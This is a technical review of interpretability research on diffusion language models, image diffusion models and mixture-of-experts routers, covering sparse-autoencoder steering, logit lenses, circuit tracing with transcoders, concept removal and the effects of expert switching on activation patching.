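Steering 30 positions at each of 30 steps makes 900 injections in Dream's response, compared with 30 in Qwen's, one per token. This may give the diffusion models less of an advantage than the counts imply, because the injected vectors don't add up from step to step. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how standard sampling recomputes the hidden states from the current tokens at every step. Only the tokens already chosen therefore carry the effect forward. Qwen's later tokens also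 depend on earlier steered ones.

Wang and colleagues' examples are also evidence against the effect of steering simply building up with each denoising step. At the same steering strength, Dream kept repeating words related to the feature with 10 steps, but used them only briefly with 50. The comparison between architectures is still unequal, because each of Dream's predictions can draw on steered positions on both sides, including masks. The same $\alpha$ can therefore be a stronger intervention in one architecture than in the other. Comparing concept gains at equal fluency would be fairer than comparing scores over the same range of strengths.

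### Choosing when to inject

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the injection is needed at every step. They divided generation into blocks of steps and measured how much the features for an attribute, such as a positive tone, grew in each block. They then made the injection in each block proportional to that growth. If 70% of the growth falls in the first block and 20% in the second, the first gets full strength and the second gets 29% of full strength (0.2/0.7).

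The timing of feature growth differed greatly between attributes and models. In MDLM, features for a text's topic reached half their total growth after 2% of the steps, and sentiment features after 23%. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the run, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter.

The team attributes Dream's pattern to its origins in a left-to-right model. But the logit lens also became less accurate late in Dream's denoising. At positions that were already visible, it recovered the right token 97.6% of the time at step 32 of 64 but only 66.4% at the last step. Some of the late growth may therefore reflect a general change in the activations rather than the formation of a topic or tone.

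The next table shows a classifier's average confidence that the text has the target attribute, with a fluency rating from 1 to 5 in brackets. The last column shows results for a difference-of-means steering vector, computed without an SAE.

| Model | No steering | SAE, constant | SAE, scheduled | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2% (2.32) | 89.5% (2.06) | 89.1% (2.15) | 69.9% (1.34) |
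| SEDD | 33.4% (2.23) | 97.7% (2.00) | 89.1% (2.17) | 97.1% (2.12) |
| LLaDA | 35.1% (3.56) | 95.0% (2.56) | 84.8% (2.97) | 52.8% (3.41) |
| Dream | 30.8% (3.75) | 99.5% (2.05) | 98.8% (2.21) | 95.5% (2.96) |

SAE features clearly steer MDLM and LLaDA better than the plain vector. In Dream, the vector gives nearly as much control as the features, with much better fluency. This is a reason to be cautious about *DLM-Scope*'s results, because Wang and colleagues did not compare their features with such a vector.

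Scheduling improves fluency in all four models but weakens the steering in SEDD and LLaDA. When Zhou and colleagues matched the two versions for classifier confidence, the scheduled one had better quality in 82.2% of comparisons. When they matched them for quality, the scheduled one had higher confidence in only 46.7%, so its advantage isn't consistent. Shuffling the order of the injection strengths would show how much the timing contributes.

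The best layer also varies. In the 12-layer MDLM, steering sentiment at layers 5–7 changed the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points, compared with 60 points at layers 9–11. But linear probes detected sentiment slightly better from the later layers. Wang and colleagues got their best results near the output.

### Feature overlap and decoding order

Wang and colleagues also used their SAEs to compare three orders in which Dream can unmask tokens. The model can choose positions at random, by the margin between the two most probable tokens, or by entropy, starting with the least uncertain prediction. For each position, they measured the overlap between the top features at successive steps by dividing the number found in both steps by the number found in either. Two sets of ten features that share eight have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67.

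On 800 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, the model answered 8% correctly when decoding in random order, 56% in margin order and 59% in entropy order. In random order, the features changed only slightly from step to step. In the other two orders, features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled, but features in deep layers kept changing even after the model had fixed the token at their position. The single most active feature was mostly stable in all three orders, so the differences between orders are in the less active features.

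The team suggests that these patterns could help in designing better decoding orders. But margin and entropy both favour confident predictions and behave almost alike, so the comparison effectively has only two cases. The order also changes what Dream writes, so the features may differ because one text contains a working solution and the other doesn't. Revealing the same finished text in each order would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the text.

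### After instruction tuning

SAEs trained on Dream's base model mostly work on its instruction-tuned version. At layers 1 to 23, they changed the tuned model's loss almost exactly as much as SAEs trained on the tuned model. At layer 27, the base SAE increased the loss much more, especially on the model's responses to instructions. Steering worked best at this layer, so an SAE trained on the tuned model would be a better choice for steering it there. Similar losses at the other layers don't show that each feature still responds to the same thing.

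### When answers settle

A diffusion model's prediction for the final answer can be right long before it writes the answer down. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, recorded when LLaDA's top prediction first matched the correct answer on GSM8K:

| Decoding order | Correct by 25% of steps | Correct by 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 7.9% | 24.2% |
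| Most confident first, with "Answer:" added as a suffix | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random | 88.5% | 97.2% |

Their method, Prophet, uses this to speed up generation. It fills in all the remaining tokens at once when the leading candidates for the answer are far enough ahead of the runners-up, which reduces the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4.

The high figures for random order are less impressive than they look. Li and colleagues counted only runs that ended with the correct answer, and random order solved 8% of GSM8K problems in Wang and colleagues' test of Dream. If LLaDA does similarly badly, the 97.2% describes a small and probably easy set of questions. The two orders also used different block lengths, 32 tokens for confidence order and 256 for random order. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that blocks of 32 make LLaDA write almost strictly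 from left to right. The reasoning near the answer therefore appears late.

A prediction can still change after its first match. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, measured when the prediction last changed in LaViDa, a diffusion model that answers questions about images. On one benchmark it settled at step 6 of 64 on average, with 89.4% of the space for the explanation still unwritten. When they cut the block length from 128 tokens to 8, it settled at step 54, with 1.7% unwritten. Part of this delay comes from the measurement, since they could record a prediction only once generation reached the answer's block.

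Answers that settle early aren't especially likely to be right. On two other benchmarks, Kim and Choi found that over 95% of the explanation was still unwritten when the answer settled, whether the answer was correct or incorrect. In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, Amador Díaz López (2026) ran Dream and LLaDA 20 times on each of 400 questions. When more of the output became fixed early in a run, the other runs on the same question were more likely to agree on the final answer, but sometimes they all agreed on a wrong one.

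Fixing an answer too soon can cause errors. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, gave models multiple-choice maths problems with a reserved space for the answer, and kept that space masked until about halfway through generation. As a control, they instead delayed a word of the reasoning that the model would otherwise have fixed at about the same time as the answer. LLaDA got 90.0% right with the answer delayed and 87.5% with the control, while Dream got 69.7% and 55.8%. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary text, because models fix an answer much earlier when it has a reserved space.

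### Lenses and probes at each step

Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens at many layers and denoising steps, and counted how often its top token matched the final text. In MDLM, agreement rose gradually with both layer and step. In the larger models, it rose sharply near the output, at layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA.

Unlike LLaDA and Dream, MDLM takes the noise level as an input and uses it to rescale its activations. A lens that omitted this rescaling matched at most about 8% of MDLM's tokens, while one that included it matched 87%. The 87% comes from the last layer, where the lens with rescaling is the same as the model's own output step. This result therefore shows that the output step needs the noise level, but not how much of the information in the middle layers depends on it.

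Lu trained linear probes on LLaDA's final layer over 32 denoising steps. Accuracy at identifying a masked word's part of speech rose from 57.9% to 60.2%, and accuracy at identifying the exact token rose from 13.4% to 15.5%. Lu concludes that the model makes coarse information available earlier, but both accuracies changed little, so they show only that part of speech is easier to read at every step. The token probe also had a harder task because there were about 3,400 possible answers and a third of the test tokens had never appeared in its training data.

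None of these SAEs or probes for text takes the denoising step as an input. Some tools for image models do, and in *DifFRACT* (2026), leaving the step out either doubled the reconstruction error for text activations or required several times as many active features.

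## Features across denoising steps in image diffusion models

An image diffusion model removes noise from a picture by running the same network at every step, on an input that changes from pure noise to a nearly finished image. A feature that controls the picture at one step may therefore have no effect a few steps later, even if the same SAE describes the activations well at both steps.

### Noise levels and the effect of a direction

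Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, describe the standard way to make training inputs, which mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The schedule $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. When it is 0.9, the input is 0.95 times the image plus 0.32 times the noise $\epsilon$. When it is 0.01, the image is multiplied by only 0.10. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$. The sampler generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing part of the predicted noise at each step, usually working on a compressed version of the image.

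Many models use a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a small bottleneck and enlarges it again, with skip connections that carry detail past the bottleneck. Its cross-attention layers bring information from the prompt into each image position. Diffusion transformers, which are newer, treat patches of the image as tokens.

Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, connect a change in an activation to a change in the image. If a researcher adds a small vector $\Delta h$ to an activation, the direction in which the sampler moves the image changes by about

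$$\Delta v \approx \kappa_t\,J_t\,\Delta h$$

where $J_t$ is the derivative of the predicted noise with respect to that activation, and $\kappa_t$ comes from the noise schedule. $J_t$ depends on the step, the prompt and the current image, so the same $\Delta h$ can move an object at one step and change only its texture at another.

Many models also run twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference:

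$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}})$$

If a feature changes both predictions by $\delta$, their difference stays the same and $\hat\epsilon$ changes by only $\delta$. Adding the feature to the prompted run alone changes $\hat\epsilon$ by $w\delta$. Adding it to the prompted run and subtracting it from the other changes $\hat\epsilon$ by $(2w-1)\delta$, or $14\delta$ at $w = 7.5$. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) use this last method because they found that a feature's effects inhibited each other when it was added to both runs.

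### Layout first, style later

Researchers found meaningful structure inside these models before they had SAEs for them. In 2022, Kwon and colleagues found directions in the U-Net's bottleneck that edit attributes of the image, according to *DifFRACT*. In 2023, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg used linear probes to read depth and object layout early in denoising.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) followed SAE features through the 50 steps of Stable Diffusion v1.4. They trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps, using the updates that three cross-attention blocks add to the residual stream. To name the features, they ran object detection and segmentation on finished images and matched each feature's active region to an object's outline. They then used the features to predict where each object named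 in a new prompt would appear in the image.

At the first step, the predicted and actual outlines had an average overlap of about 0.26 (the area they share divided by the total area they cover together). Two outlines of equal size would score this if they shared about 41% of their area. At this step, the model's own estimate of the final image still shows nothing recognizable. Because many pictures have their subject in the centre, it would help to compare this score with that of a guess based only on where objects usually appear. Accuracy had nearly levelled off by the middle step.

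Tinaz and colleagues also changed features in the bottleneck. They amplified an object's features in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere to control layout, and added a feature such as "cartoon" everywhere to control style.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to the target style | Average gain in style similarity | Visible change from style edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
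| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

The chance success rate on the layout test is 25%. The style test counts any gain in similarity as a success, so random changes might pass about half the time. The size of the gain is more informative than the success rate, and the gain is about three times as large in the middle stage as in the other two.

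The strength of the layout edits also varied by stage, from 4,000 in the early stage to 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late one, so some of the drop from 80% to 35% could come from weaker edits. Because the dictionaries are separate, a feature at one step has no counterpart at the next. The team therefore matched style features across steps by the similarity of their names, and the early "cartoon" feature may not encode a cartoon style at all.

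### One dictionary for all steps

A shared dictionary avoids this matching problem. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a model distilled from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) to generate images in one to four steps. The training activations came from four of the model's 11 cross-attention blocks, during one-step generations only. Without further training, the SAEs reconstructed activations well in four-step SDXL Turbo and in a 20-step run of SDXL itself.

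Surkov and colleagues found that the active features overlap heavily between neighbouring steps. Lei and Yao compared each step of SDXL with the first and found that, in an early U-Net block, the overlap in a concept's top five features fell from 0.746 to 0.485 over the run. The findings are compatible, since a drop of about 1% per step would add up to this decline over 50 steps.

Lei and Yao's dictionary covers four blocks and all 50 denoising steps. Each block has a small adapter that aligns its activations with the others, and a learned bias adjusts for the step. As denoising proceeds, a concept's activity shifts from the earliest block toward the later ones, although the earliest usually keeps the largest share. The shared dictionary left 40.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49.2% for four separate SAEs. But the team measured the separate SAEs on one-step generations, so the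 comparison doesn't show that sharing improves reconstruction.

The evidence is mixed on whether a dictionary needs the current denoising step as an input. Huang and colleagues rescale and shift activations according to the step before their SAE encodes them. On PixArt, a diffusion transformer, this lowered the reconstruction error on new data from 0.0123 to 0.0102. In *DifFRACT*'s comparison, step information made a difference for text activations but almost none for image activations. This may be because image activations already reflect how noisy the picture is, while the prompt is the same at every step.

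### Removing a concept

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used SAEs to stop a model from drawing particular objects or styles. They trained one SAE per block on activations from all 50 steps, in a Stable Diffusion v1.5 model fine-tuned on 20 objects and 50 styles. They score feature $i$ at step $t$ by how much its share of total activity rises when the concept is present:

$$\text{score}_i(t) = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{with}}(t)}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{with}}(t)} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{without}}(t)}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{without}}(t)}$$

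Here $\mu_i(t)$ is the feature's average activation. A feature that accounts for 5% of the activity on cat prompts and 1% on others scores 0.04. During generation, the method multiplies the highest-scoring features by a negative number. Because the score depends on the step, the method can select different features from the same dictionary at different steps.

When removing styles, the method averaged 97.85% across three measures (removing the target, keeping other styles and keeping objects), the best of the ten methods compared. When removing objects, it averaged 83.69%, well below the 94.28% of SalUn, which fine-tunes the model. Removing objects also damaged styles, and a classifier then recognized the style in only 76.78% of images.

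*SAEmnesia* (2025) objects that SAeUron's training can spread a concept over several features. Cywiński and Deja needed only 1.9 features per object on average, so the spreading seems mild on this benchmark.

Lei and Yao, by contrast, found styles harder to suppress than most of the objects they tried. Suppressing up to 50 features per block weakened styles such as cyberpunk and ukiyo-e but didn't fully remove them. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Cywiński and Deja's prompts named all the styles they later removed, whereas Lei and Yao used ordinary image captions. Lei and Yao also exclude features active more than 90% of the time, which can rule out the widespread features that make up a style.

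Their method reduced the number of images that a detector flagged for nudity from 59 to one on a standard set of 142 prompts. The best competing method left 16. Removing objects sometimes had side effects. Suppressing a horse could produce a person with a similar outline, as one would expect if the layout forms before the object's identity. Removing a green truck left green in the background. One feature responded to horses, cats and dogs, so suppressing it to remove one animal can affect the others.

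### Tracing circuits through two streams

SAEs identify features but don't show how earlier features produce later ones. Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, claims that circuits differ fundamentally between real and synthetic faces, but the evidence is too weak to rely on. Roy studied a custom model that generates 64-by-64-pixel faces, and the ratio of the two circuits' complexity was 1.01 ± 0.11, which is consistent with no difference.

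*DifFRACT* traces circuits in FLUX.1 [schnell], a large diffusion transformer that generates an image in four steps. The model's first 19 blocks process text tokens and image patches in two streams that have separate weights and exchange information only through joint attention. The next 38 blocks process both together.

The team replaced the MLPs in the first 16 blocks with transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, through a wide layer in which few features are active. It therefore shows which features the MLP turns into which outputs. Each of the 32 transcoders (one per block and stream) has 49,152 features. The tracing works as follows:

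1. Choose a prompt, a denoising step and a target feature, and record a normal run.
2. Fix the attention weights and the normalization scales at their recorded values.
3. Replace the MLPs with transcoders and add back whatever the transcoders missed, so that the output stays the same.
4. Calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to the target.
5. Repeat step 4 for the most influential sources, then remove weak features and connections.

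With the set of active features also fixed, the remaining computation is linear. The target's input is then an exact sum, apart from a constant, in which feature $i$ contributes

$$A_i = z_i\,w_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is the strength of its connection to the target through the residual stream and the fixed attention. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 1.5 contributes 3, while one with an activation of 4 and a connection strength of −0.5 contributes −2. Further terms cover the model's original inputs and the transcoders' errors.

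The sum is exact before pruning, but earlier features account for only part of it. In the pruned graphs for image features, they account for 46% of the target's value, error terms for 30% and the original inputs for 12%. For text features, earlier features account for 84%. When the team ran the model with all 32 transcoders and no error correction, the final compressed images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The graphs also don't show why the model attends where it does, because the attention weights are held fixed.

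### From the prompt to the image

The team built graphs for 20 image features at every step, and repeated the analysis on two other models at matching noise levels:

| Model | Influence from text, first step | Influence from text, last step | Connections between streams, first step | Connections between streams, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 89.9% | 5.4% | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 77.9% | 6.1% | 10.7% | 2.2% |
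| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 91.5% | 36.1% | 21.5% | 12.4% |

Part of this shift is inevitable, because the image stream contains only noise at the start. An intervention shows that the shift also matters for the finished picture. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps of FLUX.1 [schnell] removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none of 36. Both conditions used the same features, strength and number of steps, so this is better evidence than Tinaz and colleagues' comparison that timing matters.

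### Interventions chosen from a graph

A graph can reveal features that researchers would miss if they chose which features to steer only by their activity on a concept. The graph for a cat feature included a text feature that is active on "dog" and inhibits cat features. Suppressing the dog features alone turned a dog into a cat in 1 of 36 images, and inverting the inhibiting feature alone never did. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of images. However, the combined intervention suppressed the dog features at only a third of the strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inhibiting feature. The stronger suppression might have made a cat less likely.

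A test on colour is more controlled. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. The team suppressed the image feature for red, together with three text features chosen by different rules, and one annotator judged 240 images per condition without knowing which was which:

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
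| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus the three that most distinguish it from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus the three most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Steering the features chosen using the graph clearly worked better than steering the red feature alone. Compared with steering features that are often active together with the red feature, the gain of 5.4 points in colour was not statistically significant, and the main benefit was less damage to the object. That benefit is also uncertain for this model, because the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points when a vision-language model judged the results. On the other two models, the graph's advantages in both colour and damage were larger under the same kind of automatic judge.

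In another test, the team tried to remove a baseball bat's identity while keeping its shape. They suppressed text features for related words, such as "batter" and "glove", that are not active on the words "baseball bat". Human annotators judged 87.5% of the results successful, compared with 27.1% when the team suppressed the features for the bat itself. The vision-language model rated only 37.5% as successful, mainly because it still classified many of the stick-like objects as clear bats. These examples come from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they don't show how often a graph leads to a useful intervention.

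Some failures suggest that information in the text stream doesn't reach the image. For "a room without a cat", the model activates text features for emptiness, but amplifying them left the cat out of only 12.5% of images, compared with 8.75% without intervention. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed it every time. Features for numbers are imprecise. When prompts asked for five objects, the model drew 5.31 on average, and amplifying the features for "five" raised this to 6.44.

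### Where text-to-image models keep knowledge

Attempts to localize knowledge in these models began with cross-attention. According to Cywiński and Deja, two studies by Basu and colleagues (2023 and 2024) showed that changing the text input to a few cross-attention layers can alter styles, objects or facts. Later work on U-Nets also found some division of labour between blocks, but the details depend on the model:

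| Model | Objects and layout | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Layout readable from all three blocks tested | Editable in the bottleneck at middle steps |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, fine-tuned | Objects easiest to remove in one upsampling block | Easiest to remove in the next block |
| SDXL Turbo | Mostly the first upsampling block tested | Mostly the second upsampling block tested |
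| FLUX.1 [schnell] | Features for "left" and "right" around layer 7 of the text stream | Watercolour spread over text layers 6–7 and image layers 8–10 |

Findings disagree most clearly about the bottleneck. Tinaz and colleagues moved objects by editing it in Stable Diffusion v1.4, while Surkov and colleagues found that it had little effect in SDXL Turbo. Surkov and colleagues based part of their account on how many features their method selected from each block, but these counts can miss important blocks. The method selected few features from one early block, even though editing that block by hand strongly affected composition.

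Surkov and colleagues suggest that, within a single denoising step, successive blocks of SDXL Turbo set the composition, then add details, and finally fill in colour and style. Models that use many steps settle these features in a similar order across those steps. Where a model handles style may therefore depend partly on how many steps it uses.

Basu and colleagues' intervention has no direct equivalent in FLUX, which has no separate cross-attention layers through which the prompt enters. FLUX's text tokens have their own stream and change from layer to layer, so a researcher has to specify a stream and a step as well as a layer. In the text stream, the *DifFRACT* team moved an object to the right half of the image 85% of the time by amplifying "right" and suppressing "left". They found no clear position features in the image stream, but their transcoders cover only 16 of the model's 57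 blocks.

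## What a mixture-of-experts router reads and what changing its choice does

*DifFRACT* holds attention fixed to trace circuits, which leaves the attention itself unexplained. The router in a mixture-of-experts transformer raises a similar problem. A researcher who changes an activation can either let later routers choose new experts or hold the original choice fixed, and the measured effect can differ greatly between the two.

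### From scores to expert outputs

The router is usually a single matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the token's vector $x$ gives each expert a score $s_i$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The layer then runs only the $k$ highest-scoring experts, the set $\mathcal{T}$:

$$s = W_r x, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(x) + \sum_j E_j^{\text{shared}}(x)$$

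Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its weight. Some models use $p_i$ as the weight, while others rescale the selected weights to sum to one. The last term covers shared experts, which some models run on every token regardless of the scores.

Without further constraints, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Developers usually prevent this by adding a load-balancing term to the loss that encourages even use of the experts (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026, *RouterInterp*). A router's choices therefore partly reflect the need to spread tokens across experts, as well as what each token means.

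### A patch that switches experts

Suppose a layer has three experts with router scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5. It runs only the top-scoring expert and multiplies that expert's output by its softmax probability. With a weight of 1, expert 1 would raise the right answer's lead over a wrong one by 3 logits, and expert 2 would lower it by 1. A patch in an earlier layer adds 0.2 to expert 2's score and, for simplicity, changes nothing else.

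| | Second score | Expert that runs | Its weight | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 1.9 | 1 | 0.470 | +1.41 |
| After, choice frozen | 2.1 | 1 | 0.430 | +1.29 |
| After, choice free | 2.1 | 2 | 0.475 | −0.47 |

The patch lowers the lead by 0.12 logits when the choice is frozen and by 1.88 when it is free. A gradient estimate gives $-3\,p_1p_2 \times 0.2$, or −0.12, which matches the frozen result. It misses the effect of switching to expert 2 because that expert has no influence on the output at the original scores. If the layer rescaled its single weight to one, the gradient would be zero, but the patch would change the lead by −4 logits with the choice free.

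Ordinary activation patching lets the router choose different experts after a change, so it measures the change's total effect. Holding the original choice fixed isolates the part of the effect that passes through the original experts. Both measurements are legitimate, but a large total effect may depend mainly on which expert the router ranked next.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured both effects in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. At the last token of 24 multiple-choice questions, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one in two or three layers at once. They compared the resulting change in the reference answer's lead with a prediction based on first and second derivatives sampled at five points between the original and replacement outputs.

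| | Qwen3.6, later choices free | Qwen3.6, frozen | Gemma4, later choices free | Gemma4, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of effect, in logits | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Average error of the derivative prediction | 0.055 | 0.0002 | 0.122 | 0.001 |

The prediction is nearly perfect when later layers keep their experts. With routing free, increasing the number of samples from five to twenty barely helped. If $f(t)$ is the lead as $t$ goes from 0 (the original expert) to 1 (the replacement), then

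$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \left[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\right]$$

where the $\tau_j$ are the points at which a later layer switches experts. More samples improve the estimate of the integral but contribute nothing to the jumps.

Freezing the routing shrinks the average effect by less than 10%, but it can give the wrong effect for an individual intervention. For the same replacement, the free and frozen effects differed by an average of 0.058 logits in Qwen3.6, more than half the size of the average effect, and by 0.123 logits in Gemma4, about 31% of the average effect. At least one later layer changed its experts in 91.5% of the Qwen3.6 tests and 83.5% of the Gemma4 tests.

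Xu and colleagues built a predictor that adds an estimate of these switches, using recorded outputs from both selected and unselected experts. On 158 questions, it reduced the prediction error by 60% to 63% for Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% for Gemma4. But it currently takes more compute than running the model with the replacement, so measuring the effect directly is better.

Attribution to input tokens has the same difficulty. Nguyen tested integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from blank embeddings to the real ones. The tokens' shares should add up to the total change in the output score. In OLMoE, a small open mixture-of-experts model, when routing could change along the path, the median mismatch was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With routing fixed to the experts chosen for the real input, it fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. The token rankings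 were still useful, since deleting tokens in ranked order beat deleting them in random order for 91% of the predictions tested.

Attribution graphs usually avoid the problem by freezing more of the model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, which fixes every nonlinear step at its value for the prompt, much as *DifFRACT* does. In a mixture-of-experts model, those steps would have to include the choice of experts and the weight given to each. The graph could then show what the chosen experts contribute, but not why the router chose them, and it could mispredict the effect of any intervention that changes the choice.

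In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) build graphs from the most active MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. This could be more practical for models with hundreds of experts per layer, because it doesn't require training a transcoder for each expert. In dense models, these graphs scored lower than graphs built from one well-trained family of transcoders but higher than graphs built from another. Using neurons instead of transcoder features still doesn't explain the router's choice.

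### What the router can read

Because the scores are a linear function of $x$, a researcher can work out exactly which part of the residual stream affects them. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split it into a visible part and a blind part:

$$x = x_{\text{vis}} + x_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W_r\,x_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

For example, a router with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) gives the vector (3, 2, 5) scores of 3 and 2. Changing the 5 doesn't affect the choice of expert, although the chosen expert still processes it. Which parts of the vector affect the choice varies by layer, because each layer's router has different weights.

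In six models, probes on the visible part predicted the current layer's top expert with about 99% accuracy but the next layer's with only about 35%. Probes on the blind part predicted the next layer's top expert with 65% to 75% accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude that experts turn information the current router can't read into a signal for the next router.

Language, token identity and position were also easier to read from the blind part, especially in the middle layers. This may be partly because the blind part is larger. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, so its router can read at most 128 of the residual stream's 2,048 dimensions. The two parts also share information, since the current expert could be predicted from the blind part with about 67% accuracy, even though that part has no influence on the choice.

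Router scores also contain information about more abstract properties. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) labelled segments of Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning by their role, such as planning, deriving a result or checking earlier work, and trained linear probes to predict each token's label. They scored the probes by F1, averaged over the six labels. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found.

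The 128 router scores from one layer gave an F1 of 0.608, compared with 0.658 for the full residual stream at its best layer and 0.096 for always guessing the most common label. Router scores from nine layers together gave 0.659. On whole segments, router scores gave 0.709 and word frequencies gave 0.566, so wording alone doesn't explain the router scores' performance.

### Explaining a choice with SAE features

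Lasy and colleagues explain routing with a superposed specialisation hypothesis, which holds that each expert handles several unrelated narrow topics rather than one broad subject. One expert in their study responds to both C and C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

They give two reasons to expect this. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, and load balancing can force the router to spread a batch of similar text across many experts. The second reason applies mainly to small batches, and OLMoE's training batches contain 4 million tokens, probably enough to cover many subjects.

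To test the hypothesis, they took the 20 SAE features that best distinguish each expert's tokens, then sorted all the experts' features into about 50 topics. Each expert's features covered an average of 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. An expert devoted to a single broad subject would cover one topic, and randomly chosen features would cover about 16.6. Experts evidently cover many topics, but fewer than expected by chance. The method may slightly exaggerate the variety because it assigns each feature to only one expert and can separate related features.

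The features come from an estimate of what each one does to the selection. Since selection itself is a jump, Lasy and colleagues apply gradients to the routing margin:

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. Expert $i$ runs when its margin is positive. In the three-expert example, expert 2 starts with a margin of $1.9 - 2.0 = -0.1$, and the patch raises it to 0.1. The margin changes smoothly as the expert crosses the threshold, so a gradient can be informative about it even though the layer's output jumps.

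The estimated contribution of feature $f$ is

$$c_{if} = z_f\,d_f^\top \nabla_x m_i$$

with $z_f$ the feature's activation and $d_f$ its direction. If a feature contributes 0.3 to an expert whose margin is 0.1, removing the feature should lower the margin to −0.2 and exclude the expert. To rank the features, the team compares their average positive contribution on tokens that go to the expert with that on tokens that don't.

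They keep 45 features per expert. For each one, a language model reads passages in which the feature is active and the expert runs, alongside passages in which the feature is active but the expert doesn't run. It then writes a single description of the expert. Another model uses the description to predict which new passages contain tokens sent to the expert, with 15 positive and 85 negative passages per expert:

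| Basis of the prediction | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting that the expert runs | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from passages where its output is largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description from passages where its router score is highest | 0.42 | – |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The descriptions are clearly better but still unreliable. For gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp's precision was 0.47, so more than half of the passages it flagged were false alarms. In layer 12, a classifier that used the SAE features directly got an F1 of 0.73, while the written descriptions scored about 0.46. The tests differ because the classifier judges single tokens, but describing the features in words probably loses a lot of detail.

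The method also depends on the quality of the SAE. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where reconstruction was worst, a classifier using individual dimensions of the residual stream scored 0.56, while one using SAE features scored 0.44.

### Promoting and suppressing experts

Researchers can also override the router by changing its scores before the layer selects its experts. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* introduces SteerMoE, which compares how often each expert runs on paired inputs that show opposite behaviours. It then activates or deactivates the experts whose usage differs most between the two. Across 11 benchmarks and six models, this raised faithfulness by up to 27% and safety by up to 20% without retraining.

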